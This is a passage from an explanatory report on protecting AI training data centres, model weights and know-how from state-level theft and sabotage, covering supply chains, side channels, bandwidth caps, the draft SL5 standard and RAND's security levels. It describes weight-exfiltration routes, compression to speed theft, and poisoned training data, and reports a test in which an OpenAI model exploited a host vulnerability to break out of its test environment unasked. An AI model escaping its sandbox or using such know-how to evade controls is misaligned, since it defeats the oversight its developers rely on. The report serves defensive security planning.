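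States have done this before. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which made encryption devices, and weakened the devices it sold. Besides computer chips, an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before installation, according to IAPS. Suppliers can also be a way in even if their equipment is sound. RAND cites the theft of customer data from the US retailer Target, in which the attackers first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and then used its access to Target's network.

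Software also arrives through a supply chain, and AI developers adopt it quickly. In December 2022 someone attacked PyTorch through a malicious package called torchtriton. An attacker can reach many developers at once this way without breaking into any of their systems.

Monitoring usually looks for changes from a system's normal behaviour, so it can miss a part that was altered before delivery and has behaved the same way ever since. Clusters also produce many accidental faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that pass factory tests and then make calculation errors without any warning. If a sabotaged chip did the same, the operator might well take it for a manufacturing defect.

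Harris and Harris don't think checking hardware on arrival is enough against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mine to final installation. By that standard every cluster is insecure, so it is a poor guide to what an operator should fix first. Attackers also face difficulties. They may not know which building a mass-produced part will end up in, and after one discovery a supplier could lose its customers and the state its access. A spying device also needs some way to send out what it finds. Sabotage is easier in that respect because the part only has to fail.

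### Side channels

Every computer leaks information through its power use, radio emissions or response time. Someone who measures these signals, either from close by or through a device planted in the building, can sometimes work out what the machine is doing. Gladstone's investigators watched a live demonstration in which hackers reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model using only its hardware's power consumption.

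A side channel leaks information without a login or a file transfer, so the security team has nothing to find in its logs. But the amount leaked is usually tiny. At an illustrative rate of a thousand bits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. The usual worry is therefore that an attacker will steal a key and use it to read an encrypted copy of the weights stolen in some other way.

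Harris and Harris think the usual view may understate the risk, and consider it plausible that some states could extract weights directly through side channels under certain conditions. The passage that appears to give their reasons is redacted, and the demonstration involved a small model's architecture, which contains far less information than a large model's weights. RAND gives even OC5 attackers a score of 3, and its experts disagreed about side channels more than about almost anything else.

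According to IAPS, AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and the chips' secret designs make it difficult for independent researchers to check. There may be little evidence to settle the question.

### Checkpoints in storage

A company may guard its finished model carefully but keep dozens of earlier versions, called checkpoints, in ordinary storage. Each checkpoint contains the model's full set of weights at the time it was saved. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model. A thief would probably have to do some of the final tuning, but that normally takes much less computing power than the main training run.

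RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a general attack vector, and gives both OC4 and OC5 a 5 for it. The other defences hardly matter if an attacker can find a copy they don't protect.

Reading an entire checkpoint is normal in a training cluster. Software does it whenever a run restarts after a failure, and researchers do it to test how training is going. The storage is also very fast, so an intruder with the right credentials could quickly copy a model within the cluster, and the copying would look much like routine work.

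The difficult part of stealing model weights is getting them out of the cluster. IAPS considers weights "uniquely defensible" among AI secrets because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and such a large file is hard to move covertly. Some high-security sites limit how fast data can leave, but RAND's experts debated heatedly whether such limits work and whether companies could tolerate them. The main weakness of these limits is that a thief who sends out a little data at a time may escape notice, although the model will be much less valuable after a year or so.

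### Links between sites that train together

When developers spread a training run over several sites, the clusters have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights. An attacker who tapped the cable between sites and could read the traffic would see those updates as training progressed. In principle, a starting copy of the weights plus every later update would be enough to rebuild the model. An attacker who could also change the traffic could slow the run or spoil it.

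A passive tap on the cable between two sites copies the signal without disturbing it, so operators at either end may notice nothing unusual. The cable runs for many miles beyond the guards and cameras. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or put themselves in the middle of it.

Leasing private cable may not solve this. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even dark fibre, meaning unused cable that a company leases for itself, is highly vulnerable to established state techniques, but the details aren't public, so the claim is hard to assess. Tapping a cable is well within a state's abilities, and RAND gives wiretaps a 4 for OC4 and a 5 for OC5. But if the sites encrypt the traffic properly, a tap should reveal only how much data is moving and when. To read the data, the attacker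 would need the keys, which are probably easier to get from one of the data centres.

### Shared buildings and shared chips

Many AI companies rent some or all of their computing power, so they may share a building, a network or even a chip with strangers. An attacker can get inside such a site by becoming a customer. According to a Lava Labs report quoted in SecurityWeek, systems "originally designed for trusted operators" now serve unrelated customers with valuable workloads.

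If a chip's memory isn't cleared properly between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data. An attacker may break out of their software container and reach the underlying machine. Someone who rents a whole server may be able to leave altered firmware for the next tenant. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which carefully chosen patterns of memory access on a GPU corrupted a model and made it much less accurate.

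The attacker in these cases is a paying customer. The operator could watch customers more closely, but they are often paying for privacy. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma", in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to protect the building from both. Accelerators and their drivers also often lack good monitoring.

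This route is probably less of a threat to the largest training runs, because they normally take over whole machines for weeks and no outsider shares their chips. The risk is greater when a company serves its finished model from rented servers in many places, or when a smaller developer trains on a public cloud. In a shared building, somebody else also controls who can enter. According to Harris and Harris, operators mostly take their security requirements from contracts with customers, so the protection at a rented site depends on what the customers thought to ask for.

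### Evidence from real sites

Public evidence about actual break-ins is thin, and much of it comes from people who won't give their names.

Gladstone gives the most detailed account of a real site. In November 2024, its investigators visited a large cloud company's data centre containing AI clusters, with former special forces and intelligence personnel. They found the security uneven. For example, it was hard to photograph the server halls but easy to do something else, which is redacted in the public version. One of the special forces operators estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year.

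This is the source of the much-repeated claim that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months or more. Both the cost and the length of the outage are informed guesses by individuals at one site, and nobody tested the attack. Outsiders can't check the method because it is redacted, as it presumably should be. Simple, cheap additions to the building could block the least expensive versions of the attack, though this finding gets less attention.

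Sabotage could follow a theft. National security professionals described a sequence to Harris and Harris in which China waits until an American company is close to a breakthrough, steals what it needs, and then quietly disrupts the company's work while Chinese firms complete the breakthrough themselves.

National security officials and data centre operators also told the investigators about two real attacks. TIME reports that in one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading US technology company's AI data centre. The other targeted a particular component and would have shut a similar site for months if it had succeeded. TIME doesn't identify the companies, dates or culprits, or say whether the stolen property included weights.

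Gladstone's boldest claim, which it attributes to insiders at the AI companies, is that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. The joke shows that staff had little faith in their company's security, but they may have been guessing about the thefts. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that would let attackers steal weights. The researcher said colleagues had reported one of them internally, but the company had left it unfixed for months. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current security.

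Gladstone advises the US government on AI security, so it has some interest in the problem looking urgent, though that doesn't make the accounts false. Gladstone says the unredacted version circulated in the White House, so some officials could have checked what the public cannot.

IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and reached conclusions similar to RAND's, in a calmer tone. It identified side channels, altered hardware and the removal of weights as neglected dangers. Its work isn't entirely independent of RAND's, because the field is small and one of the two IAPS authors, Asher Brass Gershovich, also worked on RAND's 2026 study of insights.

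IAPS also discusses a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. The company chose not to tell the authorities because it had concluded that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. Most AI companies had no duty to report such breaches, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. This does not exclude models that got out in other ways. RAND had already counted one leading model that leaked, or arguably two, citing leaks at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson gave examples of attacks on AI software suppliers and of distillation, but no confirmed theft of weights from a data centre.

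Intrusions that the victims admitted are better evidence of weakness. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, tricked employees and hijacked phone numbers to steal sensitive information from companies including Microsoft, which builds AI clusters, and Nvidia, which designs chips for them. If a group like that could get in, it would be surprising if a well-funded intelligence agency could not, though this does not show whether one has already taken a frontier model.

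### How AI hacking changes the attacker classes

In its 2024 table, RAND put an asterisk beside the attack vectors it thought could change very quickly. These included social engineering, password guessing and all the attacks specific to AI. RAND did not mark the discovery of zero-days, and that now looks like a mistake.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. It found thousands of serious software flaws, whereas models a year earlier had been finding single or double digits, according to *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. These findings don't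 necessarily conflict, because a large count can come from a large search as well as from a more capable model.

For a training cluster, the exploitation of flaws may matter more than their discovery. Attackers don't need a secret flaw if they can use a published one before the operator installs the fix. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time from a flaw's announcement to its first use in an attack has fallen steeply since 2018, and they expect AI to make attacks cheaper. Operators may be especially slow to update firmware, because doing so can mean restarting machines in the middle of a run.

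RAND's classes of attacker combine skill, labour, money, infrastructure and access. AI makes skill and labour much cheaper but helps less with the other three, so it helps some classes more than others. An OC2 attacker has up to $10,000 to spend, and RAND put the price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. If a model can produce a working attack for less than $10,000, one person can do what used to take a criminal gang.

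RAND argued that an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different kind of problem from one with two, because they can defeat the monitoring software and backup defences as well as the outer ones. It gave OC3 a 2 for access on that scale and OC4 a 4. An OC3 gang with a model as capable as Mythos Preview would probably score above 2, and a company that built its defences to SL3 would then face attacks that RAND expected only from states.

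The most capable states (OC5) already had the maximum score of 5 for all four ways of running unauthorised code, including the use of zero-days. AI still lets them run more operations, because an OC4 operation takes about a hundred people for a year and AI can do part of their work. A state could then attack more companies at once, or keep attacking the same one.

Some routes will change much less, because a hacker with a good AI model still can't alter a shipment of controllers, tap a buried cable or get a measuring device into a guarded building. The old division between states and everyone else should hold for longer on these routes, although AI may help analyse the signals a state collects.

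Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before others exploited them. This should help most with software that somebody maintains and updates quickly, and less with old controllers and cooling equipment. The head start lasts only until attackers get a model of similar ability.

The scale may need the most revision in how it treats insiders. RAND assumed that an insider would have good access but far less expertise than a professional hacking team. An employee who can ask a capable model for help no longer fits that description. Guo and Tomlinson go further and count AI agents as insiders, since companies now let them act on their own inside the network. TIME describes a small example from a test at OpenAI. The company asked a model to retrieve some text from a program that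 had failed to start because of a bug. The model got the text by scanning the network, finding a vulnerability in the machine it was running on, and using it to break out of the test environment, none of which OpenAI had asked it to do.

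## How to build a training site that could withstand a state

In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5, its highest level of protection. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since tried to work out what such a site would need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft, version 0.1. About 100 people contribute to the technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head at Anthropic, among others, but note that they don't necessarily endorse the contents.

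The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't expect them to adopt it now. The draft therefore covers only preparations that take years, such as shielded buildings and new chip features. It contains no prices, so for now the delay and inconvenience are easier to judge than the expense.

The assumed attacker is an OC5 operation with about 1,000 people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget is about a fortieth of the estimated cost of the New Carlisle cluster, so a state could easily decide the operation is worth the money. Thiergart and colleagues assume a company close to automating AI research. By then, they argue, a model's economic value will come increasingly from doing research inside the company rather than from serving customers. This assumption matters a lot because a model used in-house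 is much easier to isolate than one that millions of people use.

### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 network holds the systems that develop, train and run protected models, and has no connection to any outside network. This air gap blocks the most ordinary attacks, such as breaking into an unpatched server from abroad or logging in remotely with a stolen password. It doesn't block every attack, because people still have to bring in data and equipment. RAND's experts thought an OC5 attacker could probably cross an air gap at a company with basic defences.

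Working without the internet is a serious inconvenience. Engineers can't download a software library when they need one, and an AI agent can't search the live web during training. The company also can't sell access to a model from inside the network, because the network has no public-facing systems. To sell the model, it has to run a copy somewhere less secure, and a thief would have reason to target that copy instead.

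This network contains weight enclaves, the only places where anyone may use the most sensitive weights, whether to train, fine-tune or run the model or to study its internal workings. Other research happens in the wider SL5 network. Experiments that an AI model designs and runs also happen there, but only on machines with few privileges. The enclaves protect the weights from an intruder or disloyal employee who has already reached the research systems. They should also stop people leaving checkpoints in ordinary storage, as long as the company treats every checkpoint of a protected model as sensitive.

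Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the enclaves. All code must pass testing before it runs, so a researcher can't open a session, try something on the model and look at the result. This is probably hardest on interpretability researchers, including those working on safety, because they need a model's weights to study what happens inside it.

The looser rules outside the enclaves are a compromise between security and productivity. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also argued for much simpler systems, because every extra component gives attackers another target.

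### What a cap on outgoing data protects

Hardware also enforces a hard limit on how fast data can leave each enclave, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't send data out any faster. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

The time needed to remove a file is t = 8S/B, where S is its size in bytes and B is the limit on outgoing data in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, two terabytes of weights would take 8 × 2,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

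| Outbound limit | Two terabytes of weights | 100 megabytes of design documents | Model output the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | Under a second | 59 million tokens a second |
| 17 Mbit/s | 11 days | 47 seconds | 1 million tokens a second |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 80 seconds | 590,000 tokens a second |
| 100 kbit/s | 5 years | 2.2 hours | 5,900 tokens a second |

The last column gives the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. Each takes 17 bits, enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of about 131,000.

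Under a cap of 100 kilobits per second, the weights would be badly out of date before a thief had copied them all. But a 100-megabyte archive of cluster designs could be sent out in an afternoon, and Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages might well fit in an archive that size if they were mostly text. An algorithmic insight can be a few lines of code, which would take less than a second to send. The cap therefore protects weights but does almost nothing to protect designs or insights, whose security depends on the air gap and on the people who work behind it.

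A slower transfer also gives the defenders more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 percent, a theft lasting 18.5 days succeeds about 83 percent of the time, while one lasting five years has practically no chance. Real detection is less regular than this, but a security team with a small chance of catching the thief on any given day can still have a good chance of doing so within a year.

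However, Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, so a limit that appears to give five years of protection might give only weeks or months. Their evidence is strongest for the factor of 16, and it comes from a model far smaller than today's frontier models. An operator should still calculate the limit from the smallest useful version of the model rather than its size on disk.

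A service that produces a million tokens a second needs 17 megabits per second for its answers alone, and at that rate two terabytes could leave the site in 11 days. A bandwidth cap tight enough to protect the weights therefore doesn't suit a mass-market service. It suits a research enclave better, but may still be too restrictive. If each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, 100 kilobits per second is enough for only about 120 copies at once, and a company with automated researchers would probably want to run many thousands.

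Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less. The enclave can send out only the model's conclusions, without its intermediate reasoning, or it can send high-level plans for less capable models outside to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes this further, with a design in which the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker one, which writes the full text. Ordinary text also compresses better than weights do, so compressing everything that leaves would allow a tighter cap. The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap, which depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants it to stay secret.

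### Signed code and protected chips

Every program that runs on an enclave's accelerators needs a cryptographic signature, which shows that the company approved it and that nobody has changed it since. This defends against altered firmware and malicious packages like the one that attacked PyTorch users in 2022. The defence is only as good as the review before signing, because harmful code that passes review also gets a valid signature.

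That review could be slow. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an IFP essay calling for a national effort to reach SL5, notes that the software at leading AI companies can run to billions of lines. Nobody can check that much code thoroughly enough to keep out a state attacker, so the enclaves would need a much smaller set of programs. Engineers, who may now change training code several times a day, would also have to wait for approval before changing anything.

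Even approved code can leak data if an attacker controls the order in which it runs. Two operations may each be safe alone but leak secrets when combined. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The chip's firmware could check that operations arrive in an approved sequence, or engineers could merge many small operations into larger units and verify each unit as a whole. It isn't clear that either would work for all the jobs an enclave has to do.

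The chips also need protection from the servers that hold them. In the proposed design, each accelerator carries a secret key from the factory and uses it to prove its identity and which firmware it started with. It receives sensitive data only after that, and the data arrives encrypted. The accelerator blocks the server's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result before restoring access. Someone who took over the management plane could still switch the machine off, but shouldn't be able to read the weights.

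Accelerators in an enclave also encrypt the data they send each other, which protects against someone tapping a cable inside the rack. Chipmakers have to build this encryption into the hardware, or it will slow the whole training run.

Current chips don't do all of this. Protection on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial chipmakers generally don't plan for physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about today's confidential computing, which is hardware that protects data in use. It proposes a separate device, a secure weight module, that would store the weights, do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case and offer only a few fixed functions to the outside.

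This chip design requires trusting the manufacturer. The accelerators would accept only firmware that the manufacturer had signed, so a state that stole the signing key, or changed the chip during production, could get around most of the other protections. The draft calls for tamper protection throughout design and manufacture, but an AI company that buys its chips can only ask for this in a contract.

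### Shielded rooms and racks

Thiergart and colleagues base the building on the rules for SCIFs, the secure rooms where US officials handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The building has no windows unless safety codes require them. Radio shielding keeps the machines' emissions inside, and separate power equipment stops anyone from learning about the work by measuring the electricity supply. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and nobody may be alone inside.

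These measures mainly protect against side channels and physical entry. Racks that process the protected models get a second layer of shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. This shielding should also prevent an AI model from communicating by varying its hardware's radio emissions. Thiergart and colleagues plan to address misbehaving models more directly in later versions.

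Shielding is probably the most expensive part of the draft, and it addresses one of the threats that RAND's experts agreed on least. A SCIF is usually a room or a floor of offices, but a training cluster fills several warehouses. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, a thousand-megawatt site has more than 7,000 racks, all of which need shielded enclosures that still let the heat out. Every pipe and power line that enters the building could also create a gap in the shielding.

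The task force hasn't decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or an entire building. These choices could change the cost enormously. A smaller drawback is that staff can't bring in phones or hold video calls.

### Links between sites

The SL5 network can span several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, even though it has no outside connections. The cables between sites run through places the company doesn't control. The draft protects them with two encryption devices from different suppliers, placed in a row at each end. An attacker who taps the cable has to defeat both, so a secret weakness in one supplier's product isn't enough. This is a reasonable precaution after Operation Rubicon, in which intelligence agencies secretly owned a supplier of encryption devices.

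Buying twice as many devices is a fairly minor expense for a site that costs billions. Reliability may be a bigger problem, because the link goes down if either device fails. The task force still has to decide how to provide backups.

Using devices from two suppliers doesn't help if both rely on the same flawed mathematics. In December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the flaws (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics but did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

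The companies and the government insisted that there was no immediate danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official who reassured the public that bank accounts were not being drained. But the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read later. An AI company would probably lose more from recorded design documents than from recorded weights, which may be obsolete by the time anyone can read them. The draft requires government-validated encryption devices but leaves many other cryptographic choices to existing frameworks. A company buying these devices today would want them to use post-quantum algorithms.

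The draft's rules for weight enclaves are stricter. Each enclave must be at a single site, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Data too large for the outbound cap must travel on encrypted drives that are physically protected in transit.

This would be a serious problem for training across several sites. If the sites have to exchange two terabytes of updates, each exchange would take 18.5 days under a cap of 10 megabits per second. A courier who delivers two terabytes once a day is much faster, averaging about 185 megabits per second. But normally all the chips combine their corrections after every training round. If a round takes ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 rounds between deliveries.

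Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could get around this by exchanging updates by courier each day. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. It may tolerate the delay better because much of the work is separate attempts. They accept that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether long-distance links can ever be safe enough.

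Developers spread training runs over several sites partly because no single site has enough power, so a company that followed the rule might have to train a smaller model than a rival that ignored it. If the encrypted links to offices also proved unsafe, researchers would have to work at the data centre. Thiergart said in 2025 that getting frontier engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard.

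### Checking hardware and data before they enter

The draft calls for inspecting hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests to find parts altered before delivery. Operators also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that security features such as memory isolation work. They keep a list of approved suppliers and buy from more than one where they can.

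Sampling is much better at finding widespread tampering than a few altered parts. If an attacker has altered one accelerator in 1,000, an inspector who checks 1,000 at random has about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one altered unit. If the attacker has altered one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10 percent. In either case, the inspector still has to recognise the change. Checking more parts, or checking them more thoroughly, delays the site's opening and leaves expensive chips unused.

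Buying from several suppliers is difficult when few exist. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report* on Gladstone's investigation, many critical data-centre components are made mostly or entirely in China, and many have waits of several years. The US government has a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can normally use it only if they are government contractors.

Training data also has to come in from outside. An attacker could plant text that teaches the model a hidden behaviour, or code written to fool an AI reviewer. All outside data would wait in a separate area while software screened it and people reviewed whatever the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. An SL5 site built to this draft could therefore protect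 its weights from theft very well and still be open to sabotage through its data.

The draft's third main open question, alongside data screening and long-distance links, is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. A less prominent question arises because the draft lets the company's own security chief certify the building. The task force isn't sure how much assurance that provides compared with government accreditation, since a company under pressure to start a training run would have an obvious reason to approve its own site.

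### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND took a different approach in August 2026 with its secure inference data centre, an SL5 site that only runs models trained elsewhere. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. An intruder who gets a program in through a one-way link can't use that link to control it or receive what it finds. The models' answers have to leave by another route, so the operator must also control what goes out through it.

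Engineers would formally verify the most sensitive components, which means proving mathematically that each one meets its specification. A proof doesn't catch flaws in the specification itself, and may not cover everything an attacker can do to the physical device. A small component with one job is much easier to verify than a general-purpose operating system, which is one reason RAND wants each part to have only the features it needs.

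*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation (Comer and Young, 2026), shows the choices behind this approach most clearly. Steve Comer of RAND and William Young began by asking which losses the owner could not accept, then removed every step and feature the site could do without. They settled on a site that can tolerate delays and interruptions, with fixed software, no networking, custom equipment and very few people inside. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

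That conclusion poses a problem for the SL5 draft, which tightens an existing catalogue of government security controls. The task force would probably reply that researchers at a training site need the freedom that Comer and Young give up.

RAND believes companies could build its design today with proven technology, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This judgement is very different from the one RAND made in 2024, but it covers a much narrower task. It also partly answers Thiergart's 2025 question about whether anyone could still run models for users at SL5. RAND thinks a limited group of users could be served if they can tolerate the restrictions.

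A secure inference site protects a model only once it arrives. If the company trained it in a less secure cluster, a spy can steal a late checkpoint there and get nearly the same model. The site would still protect users' questions and make it harder to tamper with the model while it runs. Those protections may matter more to a defence ministry than whether a rival has a copy.

The next step is detailed design and prototyping. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that government and industry run a small secure inference pilot to test feasibility and cost. The pilot would be a cheap way to get some of the prices missing from the SL5 draft.

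### Whether security can be added later

Edouard Harris of Gladstone told TIME that companies could end up with dozens of sites that are "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted". Thiergart and colleagues agree that a company can't quickly add the capabilities their draft describes. Nevo and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that adequate security might need much more investment, "starting today".

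The lower levels are quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against criminal gangs and insiders, and says companies should be able to phase them in within six to twelve months. The leading companies have apparently not finished even this work. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), said stronger defences would mean isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting what employees can see. These measures could also slow the companies' research.

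Some of the draft's measures can be added to an existing site, so the claim that nobody can retrofit one is too broad. A company could install a bandwidth cap, new encryption devices or a system for signing code in an existing building, although its researchers would need time to adapt. Shielding is harder, because it may require rebuilding walls and moving pipes around running machines, or else turning the machines off. If the owner of New Carlisle wrote off the site's $39.3 billion cost evenly over five years, a shutdown would waste about $21 million a day, or nearly $4 billion over six months.

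Chips are the hardest part of the site to speed up. Their security features can take years to develop and must be in the design before it goes to the factory, whereas New Carlisle's first buildings took about sixteen months. An AI company that wants suitable chips in 2028 has to persuade a chipmaker now to include these features, probably before it needs to choose a site. But chips are also the easiest part to replace. Operators install new accelerators every few years, so an old building can eventually have better ones.

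Companies also have a reasonable case for waiting. If the size of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest at the end of 2028 will be about eleven times the size of today's. The current sites could then do less sensitive work, and only the new ones would need SL5. A company that builds to version 0.1 might also get the shielding or size of its enclave wrong, since the task force hasn't settled either.

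Waiting risks the most dangerous models arriving before the secure sites are ready. It is also harder to justify for anything a company has to buy soon anyway. In December, for example, the NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant encryption could lead to "costly hardware replacement". Leaving space for shielding in a new building, or requiring security features in the next chip contract, should cost much less than fitting out a full SL5 site, and a company could do either before the standard is final.

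## How to protect designs and know-how that people carry in their heads

A cap on outgoing data can keep two terabytes of weights in a building for years, but it can't protect what engineers remember about how the cluster works. To protect that knowledge, a company has to limit how many people learn it and decide how far to trust them. RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights describes the measures that would probably be needed against each of its five classes of attacker.

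### Why know-how leaks more easily than weights

RAND's definition of algorithmic insights covers ways to improve training, refine a model afterwards, or make the finished model cheaper or better to run. It excludes general knowledge that is already public.

Four characteristics affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want it.

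An insight, unlike a file of weights, may exist in code, in a document and in someone's memory at the same time, and each form needs its own defence. Locking the code repository doesn't stop an engineer from explaining the technique over dinner at a conference.

RAND's example of an insight with lasting value is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, even though the theft would have given them no model to run.

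Between 2012 and 2023, the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A secret technique that halves it again is therefore worth about eight months of average progress, whether it takes 50,000 lines of code or two sentences to describe. RAND sees no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in its workshop said that even something as important as the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

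### Chip layouts, networks and schedulers

RAND's definition includes methods for spreading training over many chips but excludes computing power itself. Cluster designs, such as chip layouts and wiring plans, fall somewhere in between, but the six characteristics are still useful for comparing them. The entries below extend RAND's approach to three parts of a cluster and are not RAND's own ratings.

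| Characteristic | Chip layout | Network topology | Scheduling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often hundreds of gigabytes | The basic plan fits on a page | Many thousands of lines, but the best ideas may be short |
| Access | Chip designers and the manufacturer | Network engineers, builders and technicians | Its developers, and some of the people who run jobs |
| Medium | Design files | Drawings, settings and the cables themselves | Code, documents and memory |
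| Observability | High if the chip is on sale, low if the owner keeps it | Partly visible to anyone in the hall | Low, though customers can measure some of its behaviour |
| Transferability | Low, because it suits one manufacturing process | Moderate | High for the ideas, lower for the code |
| Shelf life | Probably a few years | Until the speed or price of links changes | Possibly several generations of chips |

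The chip layout is the most like a file of weights, because nobody can memorise it and a bandwidth cap would slow its theft. But its owner has to send it to a manufacturer, so its safety depends partly on another company. The network topology is small enough to sketch from memory, and the people who install the cables can hardly avoid seeing it.

The scheduling program is probably the hardest of the three to protect. A rival might struggle to use the stolen code without the rest of the company's software, but could apply the code's rules for placing jobs to different chips. An engineer who remembers which four network layouts performed badly in tests could also save a rival months of work, and the company may have no document to guard. RAND treated knowing what does not work as part of an insight when it sorted its workshop notes.

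### How RAND reached its conclusions

RAND's main evidence comes from 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely in their own time. RAND also held eight 45-minute interviews. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale.

RAND then compared the attackers' score with the defences' score to get a "gap score". If the experts' answers put an attack at 4 and the defence at 2, for instance, the proposed level is probably too weak. A large gap in the other direction suggests that the level is stricter than necessary.

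Most of the six attack vectors that RAND added to its earlier list involve people and what they can see or hear. They include former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, watching a building from outside, and hiding a recording device inside it. Another is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards a secret without the other person noticing. The last is poisoned training data that later makes a model leak information.

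Participants considered human intelligence the most serious category. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees and exposed passwords, because these attacks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The panel was small and mostly made up of security specialists, with only one participant listed as an expert in AI research. It was reasonably qualified to assess attacks, but less so to judge how much a defence would slow researchers down. RAND also didn't publish a table of the scores, so readers can't see how close the judgements were. *AI Security Priorities*, which shares three authors with the RAND study, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts and had a different emphasis. It recommends vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, but doesn't include vetting in its top ten priorities.

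### What each level means for an engineer

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, follow the pattern of RAND's levels for weights and add to those protections. A company can still choose different levels for the two, and RAND gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

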